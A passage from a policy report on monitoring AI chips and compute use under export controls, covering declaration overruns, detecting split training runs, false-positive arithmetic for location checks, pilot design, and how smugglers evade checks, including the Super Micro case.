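The secure counters that O'Gara and colleagues suggest would keep a lasting record of the total amount of work. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes another lasting record, in which chips occasionally save a snapshot of what they are running and inspectors later examine the snapshots on a random sample of chips. It proves that spreading a forbidden training run over more chips for less time each would not reduce an operator's risk of detection. With twice as many chips, each chip is roughly half as likely to hold a snapshot of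 the run, but the inspectors are twice as likely to pick a chip that took part.

Without such records, an auditor could rerun parts of the declared work on trusted hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists this as one way for operators to show what their chips were doing. Rerunning the work can confirm that it was real, but cannot reveal hours that the operator left out of its logs.

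### Innocent overruns and amended declarations

Many projects will use more compute than planned for innocent reasons, such as crashes. Suppose the 700-chip project saves its progress every two hours. A crash then destroys an hour's work on average, or 700 GPU-hours. Five crashes in a week would waste 3,500 GPU-hours, or 3.5% of the declared total.

| Cause | What the readings show | Evidence for the auditor |
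|---|---|---|
| A failed training run | A long job stops, and a similar one starts from the beginning | Error logs and the abandoned model |
| Frequent restarts | Small overruns in weeks with hardware faults | Fault reports and saved copies of the model |
| Repeated experiments | Many short jobs with slightly different settings | The developer's experiment records |
| Growing demand for a service | A steady rise that follows the number of users | Traffic or sales figures |

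Discarded experiments can make measured compute exceed the reported figure even when a developer reports correctly. Erben and colleagues recommend leaving these experiments out of a model's total training compute under the EU's AI Act, although they can use a significant amount of compute. A developer could therefore report 1.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for a finished model after its chips had done 1.5 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A compute declaration should include the experiments, because the meter will count them.

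Overruns caused by growing demand are probably the easiest to handle in advance. If a service that starts at 100,000 hours a week grows by 2% a week, it will fill all 700 chips after about eight weeks. The customer can predict this and amend its declaration.

Suppose a customer files an amendment in week 5 that raises the declared weekly figure to 110,000 hours from week 6. The software should compare the first five weeks with the old figure and later weeks with the new one. It should also carry the running total forward. If each amendment reset the total to zero, a customer could avoid the limit by filing one whenever the total came close to it.

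A failed run is harder to predict, so the customer may need to correct a past week's declaration. The IAEA's rules for correcting nuclear accounts are a useful model because they require each correction to identify the entry it changes. The registry could keep both versions of a declaration with their filing dates, and an auditor could check the reason for any correction filed after a flag.

Amendments need some limit, because a customer could otherwise raise its declaration to 117,600 hours a week, which those chips could never exceed. A small increase might take effect automatically, while a large increase, or a third increase in a row, could require evidence.

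### Joining records from several accounts or providers

Suppose a customer declares 100,000 hours a week in total but buys 45,000 from each of three cloud providers. Each provider sees less than half the declared amount, so the overuse is visible only in the combined total of 135,000. Detecting it mainly requires matching the customer's records across providers.

As with the TPP threshold, someone first has to establish which accounts belong to the same customer. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes making each provider responsible for identifying customers who use several accounts. Providers already hold billing addresses, payment details and internet addresses that could help.

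The records all need to count the same kind of hours, either allocated or running. Resale can cause double counting, because a large provider may rent chips to a smaller one that rents them on to the customer, and both will log the same hours. Recording each chip's registry entry with its hours would show which hours were logged twice.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the most developed published method. "Compute structuring" means splitting or disguising work to stay below a legal limit, as people split bank deposits to avoid reporting rules. For each customer, the method collects every job that might be part of a training run. A job qualifies if it performs many operations in total, runs at high speed, or uses fast connections between servers.

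The method then checks for combinations of jobs that together exceed the limit. It adds up jobs that run one after another, because each could continue training the same model, and simultaneous jobs that exchange enough data to be parts of one run. For a legal limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, Seferis and Fist suggest treating 10<sup>24</sup> as a high total for a single job, so that the method doesn't miss the pieces of a larger run.

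Their assumptions are fairly demanding. Fewer than ten providers can be capable of the largest training runs, and these providers must check customers' identities and share reports on large jobs. The first assumption fits *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which argues that a well-chosen limit could force an evader to split its work among more than ten providers. This helps only with the largest runs, because a customer hiding 35,000 hours a week could use two or three small providers.

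Seferis and Fist tested the method only by reasoning through scenarios, not on real cloud records, so its false-positive rate is unknown. They accept some unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer training runs. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) argues that the defence fails if customers can disguise training as other work. The broad definition of a possible training job partly answers this objection, because adding fake activity to a job cannot reduce the operations it needs. But the definition would also include many large jobs that are not training.

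Seferis and Fist say their method fails when the parts of a training run exchange almost no data. Such runs are becoming easier to arrange. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet on separate groups of chips that synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

Comparing measured compute with a declaration is less vulnerable to this. A monitor that knows three accounts belong to one customer can add up their hours whether or not the jobs exchange data. But the monitor needs records of small jobs as well as large ones. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service* recommends monitoring use below reporting thresholds, partly to reveal such splitting.

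Providers may be reluctant to give competitors customer details, and US antitrust law may restrict this. Each provider could instead send a central body a coded customer identifier, the chips used and the hours. The body would need to add up only the hours and would not have to see anyone's code or prices.

### The right amount for the wrong purpose

Tests that compare only the quantity of compute will miss a customer that declares 100,000 hours for a speech model and spends exactly 100,000 training a cyberweapon, but they will flag a speech project that runs 30% over because of a software bug.

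The purpose of compute often matters more than the quantity, so the monitor also has to classify the work, for instance from its pattern of power use. Nuclear safeguards largely avoid this difficulty, since the IAEA does not have to determine what missing plutonium was for.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method for detecting training in simulated power readings from facilities that claimed to run only inference. With at least two meter readings a second, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of the eight ways of hiding training that were tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work in each training cycle succeeded. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per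 run.

This disguise could make the overuse tests more useful. In small-scale training, Kimpson and colleagues found that an operator using it needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. An operator that hid its training this way would have to declare about two to four times the usual hours under some other purpose, or risk being flagged for overuse.

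## False positives: how many to expect and where to set the threshold

Any monitor that looks for misplaced chips or undeclared compute will also flag some owners who have done nothing wrong. If violations are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise more false flags than true ones.

### How precision depends on the base rate

Three figures determine how far an auditor can trust a flag:

- The base rate is the share of monitored chips that are actually in violation.
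- The detection rate is the share of those chips that the monitor flags in a stated period.
- The false-positive rate is the share of compliant chips that it flags in the same period.

Multiplying the base rate by the detection rate gives the true flags, as a share of all chips. Multiplying the compliant share by the false-positive rate gives the false ones. Precision, the share of flags that turn out to be real violations, is the true flags divided by all flags:

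precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]

Suppose a registry lists 1 million chips, and each quarter the monitor flags 90% of the diverted chips that still respond and 0.1% of the compliant ones. The table compares two base rates.

| | 1% diverted and still answering | 0.01% diverted and still answering |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted chips | 10,000 | 100 |
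| True flags | 9,000 | 90 |
| Compliant chips | 990,000 | 999,900 |
| False flags | 990 | 1,000 |
| Precision | 90% | 8% |

Although the software is the same in both columns, nine out of ten flagged chips in the first have been diverted, compared with only one in twelve in the second. True and false flags are equally common when about 0.11% of the chips, or 1,100 in a million, are diverted.

When diversion is rare, reducing false positives improves precision much more than catching the last few smugglers does. In the second column, raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% would increase precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would increase it to 47%.

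A precision of 8% can still be useful. An auditor who picked chips at random would have to inspect about 10,000 to find one that was diverted, so a flagged chip is about 800 times more likely to be diverted than a random one. But the owner of a flagged chip is probably innocent, so the auditor should treat the flag as a reason to ask a question.

A false-positive rate of 0.1% per quarter is also harder to achieve than it sounds. Avellar and Grunewald cite a replacement rate of 0.45% a year, at which technicians would replace about 1,125 of a million chips every quarter. If nobody recorded these replacements in the registry, they alone would produce more false flags than the 1,000 in the table.

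### Why 3% is the wrong base rate

Epoch AI's median estimate is that roughly 3% of the world's AI compute had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Using 3% as the base rate would give a precision of about 97%, which is almost certainly too optimistic.

The main problem is that the 3% includes chips that would never report to a monitor. No registry existed when smugglers diverted them, and their holders are unlikely to enrol them now. A smuggler who knows that a chip reports its location can also keep it offline. The monitor may then flag the chip for not reporting, but the chip does not count among the diverted chips that still report.

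Suppose 3% of a million registered chips, or 30,000, had gone to China, and only one in 100 of those still responded to the location test. The test would then cover 300 chips in China and about 970,000 elsewhere. It would raise 270 true flags and 970 false ones, for a precision of 22%. The one in 100 is a guess, as any other figure would be, and the precision depends heavily on it.

The 3% is also a share of computing capacity, not of chips. It is uncertain, since Epoch AI's interval corresponds to about 1.3% to 7%.

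An average also hides how unevenly diversion is spread. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI draws on, the cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. If smugglers took the other 50,000, the base rate at that company was 37%. Nobody has proved this, and Epoch AI's model allows for Megaspeed having diverted none. Most other owners have probably diverted nothing. The same reading should therefore worry an auditor more when the owner's imports and inventory already disagree.

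### Testing every day

A false-positive rate means little unless it comes with a period. If the 0.1% applied to each daily test, a compliant chip would face it 91 times a quarter. With independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag would be

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>91</sup> = 8.7%

At that rate, daily tests of a million chips would flag 87,000 compliant ones every quarter. They would also catch nearly every diverted chip whose answers were not faked, but precision would still fall from 90% to about 10% in the first case above, and from 8% to about 0.1% in the second. Keeping the quarterly false positive rate at 0.1% would require a daily test that wrongly flags a compliant chip only about once in 91,000 tests.

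The monitor can get close to that by requiring two suspicious days in a row. If errors are independent, the chance of false readings on two successive days is one in a million. A quarter contains 90 pairs of successive days, so about 90 of every million compliant chips would be flagged per quarter. A diverted chip with a 90% chance of failing each day's test would almost certainly fail twice in a row within the first week or so. Requiring a second suspicious day therefore delays detection by a few days and removes more than 99.8% of the false flags.

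The same arithmetic applies to compute. In the example with a weekly running total, the test flagged each honest project about once in 75 years, so monitoring 10,000 such projects would produce about 130 false flags a year. The simpler test with a 9,000-hour margin, which falsely flagged each project once in 14 years, would add roughly 700 more.

### When errors share a cause

Those calculations assume that errors on different days are independent, but network problems often break that assumption. If an internet provider sends a site's traffic over a longer route for two weeks, the chips will look too far away on all 14 days, and a second test during that time will give the same wrong result.

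Suppose that after one false reading, the next day's reading is also false half the time. The chance of two in a row is then 0.1% × 50%, or 500 in a million, compared with one in a million for independent errors. Requiring a third or fourth day also helps less than it would if errors were independent.

A second test is more useful if its errors have different causes from the first test's. The rare case has 90 true flags and 1,000 false ones. If auditors followed each flag with a live video check that detects 90% of missing chips and wrongly fails 5% of the chips that are present, they would confirm 81 of the true flags and 50 of the false ones, raising precision from 8% to 62%. A network detour does not change which servers are in a room, so the errors in the two checks should be largely independent unless both rely on the same mistaken registry entry.

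Shared causes also trigger false flags on many chips at once. An average of 1,000 false flags a quarter could come from 1,000 separate errors around the world or from one outage at a site with 1,000 chips. The false-positive rate per chip is the same in both cases, but 1,000 separate errors would overwhelm most audit teams, while the outage might take one phone call to resolve.

### Flagging chips or flagging sites

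For that reason it makes sense to open cases by site, but the monitor then needs a rule for how many flagged chips make a site suspicious. One is too few, because at a false-positive rate of 0.1% per chip per quarter, a compliant site with 1,000 chips would average one false flag a quarter, and 63% of such sites would have at least one.

The table shows the effect of stricter rules for 1,000 sites with 1,000 chips each. It assumes that chip errors are independent and that the monitor detects 90% of diverted chips.

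| Suspicious chips needed to flag a site | Compliant sites flagged per quarter | Chance of flagging a site with 5 diverted chips | With 20 diverted chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 632 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 3 | 80 | Over 99% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 4 | 82% | Almost 100% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.2% | Almost 100% |

A rule of five works well here. It would flag almost any site that had lost 20 chips and give auditors only about four false cases a quarter. If all 100 diverted chips in the rare case came from a single site, the monitor would raise one true site flag and about four false ones, a precision of about 20%, compared with 8% when chips are flagged separately.

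A smuggler who took two chips from each of 50 sites would usually stay below the limit. This is another reason to group chips by owner or reseller as well as by site. Small sites also need their own rule, because a company with eight chips could lose half of them without reaching the limit of five.

Outages have to be handled separately, because they make every chip at a site look suspicious and would exceed any of these limits. One outage or detour a quarter at 2% of the sites would add 20 false cases, far more than the four from independent errors. A site's false-positive rate therefore depends mostly on how often its network has outages or detours and how well the software recognises them, so it cannot be worked out from tests on individual chips.

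### Choosing the threshold

A looser threshold catches more diverted chips but also flags more chips that are compliant. The example below shows three possible thresholds for a million chips, of which 1,000 are diverted and still responding. The rates are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 98% | 1% | 980 | 9,990 |
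| Middle | 90% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.01% | 700 | 100 |

The choice depends partly on how much worse it is to miss a diverted chip than to investigate a compliant owner. Moving from the strict setting to the middle one catches 200 more diverted chips and adds 899 false flags, or about 4.5 wrongful inquiries for each extra chip caught. Moving from the middle setting to the loose one catches only 80 more and adds 8,991 false flags, or about 112 wrongful inquiries for each. If missing a diverted chip is 20 times as bad as a wrongful inquiry, the middle setting is the best of the three.

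For a single chip, the same reasoning gives a general rule:

flag if probability of diversion > cost of wrongful inquiry ÷ (cost of wrongful inquiry + cost of missed diversion)

If missing a violation is 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm, a flag is worth raising only when the chance that it is real is at least 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. The weakest flags have to meet this limit, because the average can mislead. Overall precision at the loose setting is 9%, which is above the limit, but fewer than 1% of the flags that only the loose setting would raise are real.

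The best threshold becomes stricter as diversion becomes rarer. If only 100 of the million chips were diverted, moving from the strict setting to the middle one would add 45 wrongful inquiries for each extra chip caught, so the strict setting would be better.

The harm from a missed violation or a false positive is hard to put in dollars. A chip's market price is a poor measure of the harm it could do in a weapons programme. A wrongful inquiry takes up auditors' and owners' time, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that false positives could needlessly disrupt chip users' work. False positives would do much more harm if a flag automatically slowed or disabled the chip. The IAPS brief would allow such measures only after thorough testing of the system's accuracy.

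The choice of threshold may depend on how many flags auditors can investigate, even before costs are considered. Suppose they can investigate 1,000 flags a quarter, choose them at random and always reach the right answer. With the loose setting, they would find only 89 diverted chips, because they would spend most of their time on false flags. They would find 474 with the middle setting and 700 with the strict one. A limit of this kind is realistic, since BIS made only about 1,000 checks on buyers in all of 2021.

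Ranking flags by strength would let auditors avoid some of this waste, whatever the setting. They could also respond to weak evidence with steps that take little effort. A slightly slow answer might trigger another automatic test. If the delay persists, auditors might email the owner, and if it persists on several chips, they might ask for a video check. Each step can then have its own threshold.

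A strict setting also misses fewer diverted chips than the table suggests, because a diverted chip usually stays diverted and can be caught later. A monitor that catches 70% of such chips each quarter will have caught 91% after two quarters if its misses are independent, which they will not be if a smuggler has found a way to beat the test.

### Measured error rates in similar systems

The 0.1% in these examples is an assumption. No one appears to have published a measured false-positive rate for location checks on AI chips in routine use, and in 2025 O'Gara and colleagues listed reducing false positives as an open research question. For checks on compute use, the nearest figures are the false-alarm rates Kimpson and colleagues reported for simulated power readings.

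The closest comparison with measured results comes from websites that check a visitor's location, for example to make logins more secure. *Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) describes a system with three landmarks around a visitor's claimed location. The landmarks exchange timed messages through the visitor's browser and use the delays to judge whether the visitor is inside the triangle they form. The system repeats the measurement many times and accepts the claim if enough rounds support it.

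The researchers tested it in North America on 80 computers with known locations, using 34 different triangles. The results below exclude honest computers close to the edge of a triangle.

| Rounds of measurement | True claims rejected | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| 100 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| 600 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

Going from 10 rounds to 100 halved the false rejections, but another 500 rounds made no difference. If errors were independent and each round wrongly failed an honest visitor 20% of the time, a majority rule would reject about 3% of honest visitors after 10 rounds and practically none after 100. The 2% still rejected therefore probably had persistent problems with their connections.

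That inference rests on very few cases. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) reports a sample of 146 true claims and 2,301 false ones, so a rate of 2.0% means that at most three honest computers were wrongly rejected, and a rate of 4.1% means about three more. Many of the test computers were also on research networks, which may perform better than the commercial internet. Adding simulated Wi-Fi delays raised false rejections to 4%.

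A similar test on web servers gives a clearer example of false positives with a shared cause. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) checked the locations of 83 university websites from 20 landmarks. The system wrongly rejected two of them, or 2.4%, though with so few sites the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 8%. The same very slow landmark contributed to both errors. The system tried several sets of landmarks before rejecting a site, but few landmarks were available in that region. Testing the landmarks beforehand might have prevented both errors.

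The server test also tried 100 false claims and accepted none, which the paper attributes to limited testing. With only 100 attempts, the true rate of accepting false claims could still be as high as 3%. These claims were also easy to reject because the servers were on other continents.

If a chip monitor had the same error rates as the browser test, with 2% false positives and 1% false negatives, it would wrongly flag about 20,000 of every million compliant chips each time it ran. If 1% of all chips were diverted, 33% of the flagged chips would be diverted ones. If 0.01% were diverted, that share would fall to 0.5%. Error rates should be lower for chips in most places, because chips have wired connections and stay in one building for months. The monitor also usually has to rule out only a distant country, whereas the triangles in the browser test were roughly 200 to 800 km across. Near borders,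 the error rates may be similar to those in the browser test.

The browser system's method of setting the threshold applies to chips more directly than its error rates do. Before checking a visitor, the system's landmarks can measure computers known to be inside the triangle and use the results to choose how much delay to tolerate and how many rounds must agree. A chip monitor could do the same in each region with chips that an inspector has recently seen.

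### A pilot to measure the missing rates

Nvidia is in the best position to run a large test, because its Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. On 30 November 2026, the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use the software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Nvidia also plans to inspect chips in person after delivery, according to TechRadar. Those visits could confirm where the chips really are.

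At first, the pilot should record flags without acting on them. Nvidia or BIS would set the thresholds using data from half of the sites and then measure the error rates at the other half, because error rates measured on the data used to choose a threshold are usually too low. Running the pilot for a full year would cover hardware replacements, changes of network provider and at least a few resales.

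The number of sites matters more than the number of chips. If a test of independent cases produces no false flags, the highest rate still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by the number of cases. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would therefore take 3,000 chips if their errors were independent. For chips that share a site, statisticians use a smaller effective number:

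effective number = chips ÷ [1 + (chips per site − 1) × correlation]

With 1,000 chips at each of 100 sites and a correlation of 0.1 between errors at the same site, the 100,000 chips provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. Adding more chips at those sites would barely help, because no site can provide more information than ten independent chips would. The pilot would need about 300 sites, including some near borders and some in countries with poor internet routing. The actual correlation is unknown, so the pilot should report it.

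Measuring the detection rate requires chips whose actual location differs from their registered one. The easiest way to create this mismatch is to enter false sites in a test copy of the registry, such as listing chips in Singapore as in Tokyo, and count how many the monitor flags. Nvidia could also move some chips legally without telling the people who run the monitor. If they flagged 45 of 50 moved chips, the estimated detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. Chips that Nvidia sold legally in China, such as the H20, would be a more realistic test, but their owners may not want to take part. None of these tests would show how well the monitor performs against a smuggler who is trying to evade it.

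Inspectors would also need to check a random sample of chips that raised no flag. If they visited only flagged chips, they could work out precision but not how many diverted chips the monitor had missed. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would suit this purpose. An owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send a particular chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office, where staff would check its identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, and lending owners a replacement while the chip is away.

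These returns could rule out a high base rate of diversion but not a low one. If 300 randomly chosen chips all arrived on time, the base rate would probably be below 1%. Showing that it was below 0.01% would take 30,000 returns, more than any embassy could handle. An estimate that low would have to come from years of audited flags.

For compute, the pilot could follow a few hundred declared projects and have auditors check the logs of every flagged project and a random sample of the others. Results for both kinds of flag would need to include the number of chips, projects and sites, the length of the period, how often the monitor ran each test, and the cause of each false flag.

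## Evasion: what the monitoring misses and what covers the gap

A pilot with cooperative owners would measure accidental errors, but a smuggler causes errors on purpose by making one of the monitor's assumptions false. Monitoring assumes that the chip sends reports, its identity and the timing measurements are genuine, the landmark is trustworthy, the declaration is complete, and the named customer is the real user. No single check confirms all of these assumptions, so each needs supporting evidence that the evader does not control.

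### Chips that have not started to report

The monitor cannot check any chip between export and installation, because the chip has no power or network connection during that time. If an installed chip stops responding, the monitor still has its earlier responses for comparison, but it has none for a chip that has never responded.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that timing would not detect a diversion during transit. Smuggling typically happens at that stage, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Grunewald told the publication that a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Chips that take this route may never be switched on outside China.

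An expected installation date in the registry turns the silence into evidence. Once the date has passed, the monitor can count the missing chips:

overdue chips = chips shipped − chips that have answered − chips reported returned, lost or destroyed

The installation deadline determines how many chips can disappear before any are flagged. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants diverted about $510 million of servers between late April and mid-May 2025, or roughly $170 million a week. If buyers had 60 days to install their chips, about $1.5 billion of servers could be diverted at that pace before anyone missed a deadline. An exporter could limit the loss by holding each shipment until most chips in the previous one had responded from their registered site, but this would also delay honest customers whose buildings were unfinished.

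Shipping records cover part of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald suggest comparing the export licence with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving records, but they rate these checks low because people can forge documents. *A la caza del chip de IA* (El Español, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending more than $300 million of GPU servers to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. Even an honest carrier may miss a diversion. The Super Micro indictment describes servers repacked in unmarked boxes, which a carrier could have recorded correctly without knowing what was inside.

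### Replicas in place of chips

Someone may present a label, a replica or another machine in place of the registered chip.

The Super Micro case is the best-documented example, though much of it is still allegation. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. The defendants allegedly sent massive quantities of them to China and set out thousands of non-working replicas in their place to fool the manufacturer's own auditors in August 2025. Prosecutors say that some of the same replicas, with labels and serial-number stickers attached, were later used to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local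 law firm during the visit.

One of the three men, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four conspiracy counts on 8 October 2026 (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The third man was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

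Visits and labels are therefore not enough. Inspectors also need to switch on a sample of the servers and request attestation, which a replica cannot pass. They should connect to each server directly, so that the answer cannot come from a machine elsewhere. The sample can be small. If one server in ten were a replica, testing 29 chosen at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all of them were replicas, the first test would find one.

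A warehouse may not have enough power to run AI servers, so inspectors could take a few to a working data centre and run them there. Long storage should also prompt inspectors to ask why the servers are not in use. If a company writes off $510 million of servers over five years, the servers lose about $8.5 million in value each month they sit in boxes, and few buyers of scarce chips would accept that without a reason.

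Attestation would not help if someone had extracted a chip's key. The proposed fingerprint checks might help, but nobody has yet shown that they work across a large registry.

### False delays and false landmarks

A chip's owner may try to alter the delay that a landmark measures. Slowing an answer achieves little, because a slow answer never clears a chip. The danger is an answer that arrives sooner than the monitor's speed limit allows.

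The monitor can reduce this danger by basing its limit on the speed of light in a vacuum instead of in fibre, but this leaves more chips near borders unresolved even though they report their true location. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near high-risk countries as another defence.

Someone may also gain control of a landmark and report false measurements. Repeating the test with the same landmark would not reveal this, but a second landmark nearby, run by a different organisation, could. If each had an independent 1% chance of being compromised, both would be compromised once in 10,000 cases. The chances are not independent if one company runs both landmarks on the same software. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the landmarks, and Nvidia's planned check uses Nvidia's own servers, so there is currently no second operator. Transformer reports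 that an H100 demonstration used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so a second operator may not be hard to find.

Electricity use is a check on both failures, because a false delay does not change how much power a building draws. If a hall draws far too little power for the chips that appear to be there, the chips are either idle or somewhere else.

### Missing work and hidden customers

An operator may omit work from its declaration and logs. Avellar and Grunewald concede that most of their proposed checks rely to some degree on material from the exporter or chip owner, who could falsify it. An auditor therefore learns more from records made by someone else.

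Suppose a provider owns 2,000 B200s and its logs show half of them idle all month. At about 2 kW for each busy chip, the data hall should draw somewhat more than 2 MW. A reading near 4 MW from the electricity company would suggest that the chips logged as idle were running. If the provider also left a customer out of its logs, the customer's invoices and bank payments might still show the rental. These records help only if the auditor can obtain them, and work split across several providers will show up only when someone combines those providers' records.

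Companies may also fail to report a customer that has crossed a reporting threshold. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS software compare the reports it receives with export licences and shipment records. If shipments to a customer exceed the threshold and no report exists, the software would notify a human reviewer.

Employees are another source of evidence, even when the paperwork is false. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, supports a Senate bill that would give whistleblowers 10–30% of the fines collected for export violations, or $5 million to $15 million on a $50 million fine. This would give the technicians who unplug a thousand chips and the clerks who prepare the invoices a reason to come forward.

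The customer named in a contract may be acting for someone else. Timing and usage readings cannot reveal this, so detecting it requires records of who owns the customer, who pays its bills and who logs in. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to collect the names of owners, directors and major shareholders and screen them against government lists, probably with commercial software. The software can miss a hidden owner if its data are incomplete or out of date.

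Front companies can obtain chips in very large quantities. The Chinese technology company Huawei allegedly used them to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership* by CSIS, a Washington think tank. TSMC made those chips to order, so a registry of finished Nvidia chips would not have included them.

### Brokers, commercial buyers and state-backed groups

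Avellar and Grunewald consider three kinds of adversary: companies set up mainly to broker sales to forbidden destinations, commercial buyers that use shell companies or intermediaries, and well-resourced groups linked to a state. They rate a check high if it would be difficult for any of these to evade, medium if a sophisticated actor could find a way around it, and low if a moderately resourced actor could do so alone.

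Avellar and Grunewald give high ratings to on-site inspections, random return requests and delay-based timing. They rate video inspections, customer identity checks and compute audits as medium, and document checks and comparisons with a customer's line of business as low. They say these ratings reflect their judgement, not empirical testing. The high ratings seem generous for checks used alone, since the paper describes an alleged attempt to deceive inspectors and several ways timing could fail.

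The table shows which layers should stop each adversary if the ratings are roughly right.

| Adversary | Layers expected to stop it | What it may still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Brokers | Installation deadlines, timing, random returns, and visits with attestation | Document checks, and any check that comes after the company has closed |
| Commercial buyers using intermediaries | Timing if they move the chips; ownership checks, payment records and compute audits if they rent them | Ownership checks, if the intermediary has a real business of its own |
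| State-backed groups | Visits with attestation, random returns and timing from independent landmarks, used together | Identity and line-of-business checks, and possibly any one technical check |

Brokers may be the easiest to stop because they have to buy, move and sell hardware. In March 2026, the US charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a California company to ship illegally to China through Thailand, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial*. If such chips had reached China, they would have missed their installation date in Thailand. Most of the location layers do not apply to a commercial buyer that rents, because it has no hardware to move.

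State-backed groups are the hardest case. They may have the laboratories to attack a chip's key and the money to buy a legitimate company as a front. Software alone seems unlikely to stop them, so a more realistic aim for monitoring is to make them use methods that are slow, expensive or visible to intelligence agencies.

Real schemes can also combine these types. The Super Micro indictment describes brokers, a Southeast Asian buyer and people inside the manufacturer working together. Insiders can supply convincing internal paperwork for a false order, which weakens the document checks that should catch an ordinary broker.

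### Whether imperfect checks deter smugglers

Industry groups doubt that mandatory tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In a 2025 letter quoted by Transformer, the association and other groups warned that the act could fail to achieve "its stated goals".

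The Foundation for American Innovation accepts that software checks are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware. It argues that they would still deter smuggling, especially to large data centres, where someone would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that each check makes evasion somewhat harder and that the difficulty compounds when several operate together.

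Tracking now looks feasible, and cost is not a strong objection to it, but it could still be easy to fool. H100 prototypes exist, and Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found timing to be the cheapest of the bill's options.

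Much of the disagreement is about how the cost of evasion grows with the number of chips. Suppose a chip is worth $40,000. If faking its location takes $10,000 of laboratory work, a smuggler with 10,000 chips must spend $100 million, and the supporters are right that scale helps the monitor. If instead a single $2 million effort works for every chip at a site, the cost per chip is $20,000 for 100 chips but $200 for 10,000. The check would then deter small smugglers but barely affect large ones. Both sizes matter, because Grunewald told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

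The Super Micro case offers some evidence for each side. The prospect of audits did not deter the alleged scheme, which supports the critics. But hiding it allegedly took thousands of replicas, rented warehouses, false records and encrypted messages, and surveillance cameras filmed people preparing the replicas. Supporters predict that evasion will take this kind of effort and leave traces like these. The case cannot show how often evasion succeeds, because undiscovered schemes don't lead to indictments.

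Deterrence also depends on who bears the loss. A timing check usually finds a diverted chip after the seller has been paid, and Infobae notes that the bill would let authorities locate such a chip but not disable it. The seller therefore has little to fear unless authorities can use the registry to trace the chip to the seller. If they can, even a weak check can stop a repeat smuggler. If each shipment had an independent 10% chance of exposure, a broker would have only a 12% chance of completing 20 shipments without being exposed, while a shell company that closed after one shipment would have a 90% chance.

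Neither side appears to have published a test in which skilled people try to fool a working monitor. Nvidia or BIS could commission one using chips in known locations, give the testers a fixed budget, and track how many chips they disguised, how much each disguise cost, and which other records exposed the attempts.

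## From a flag to an audit

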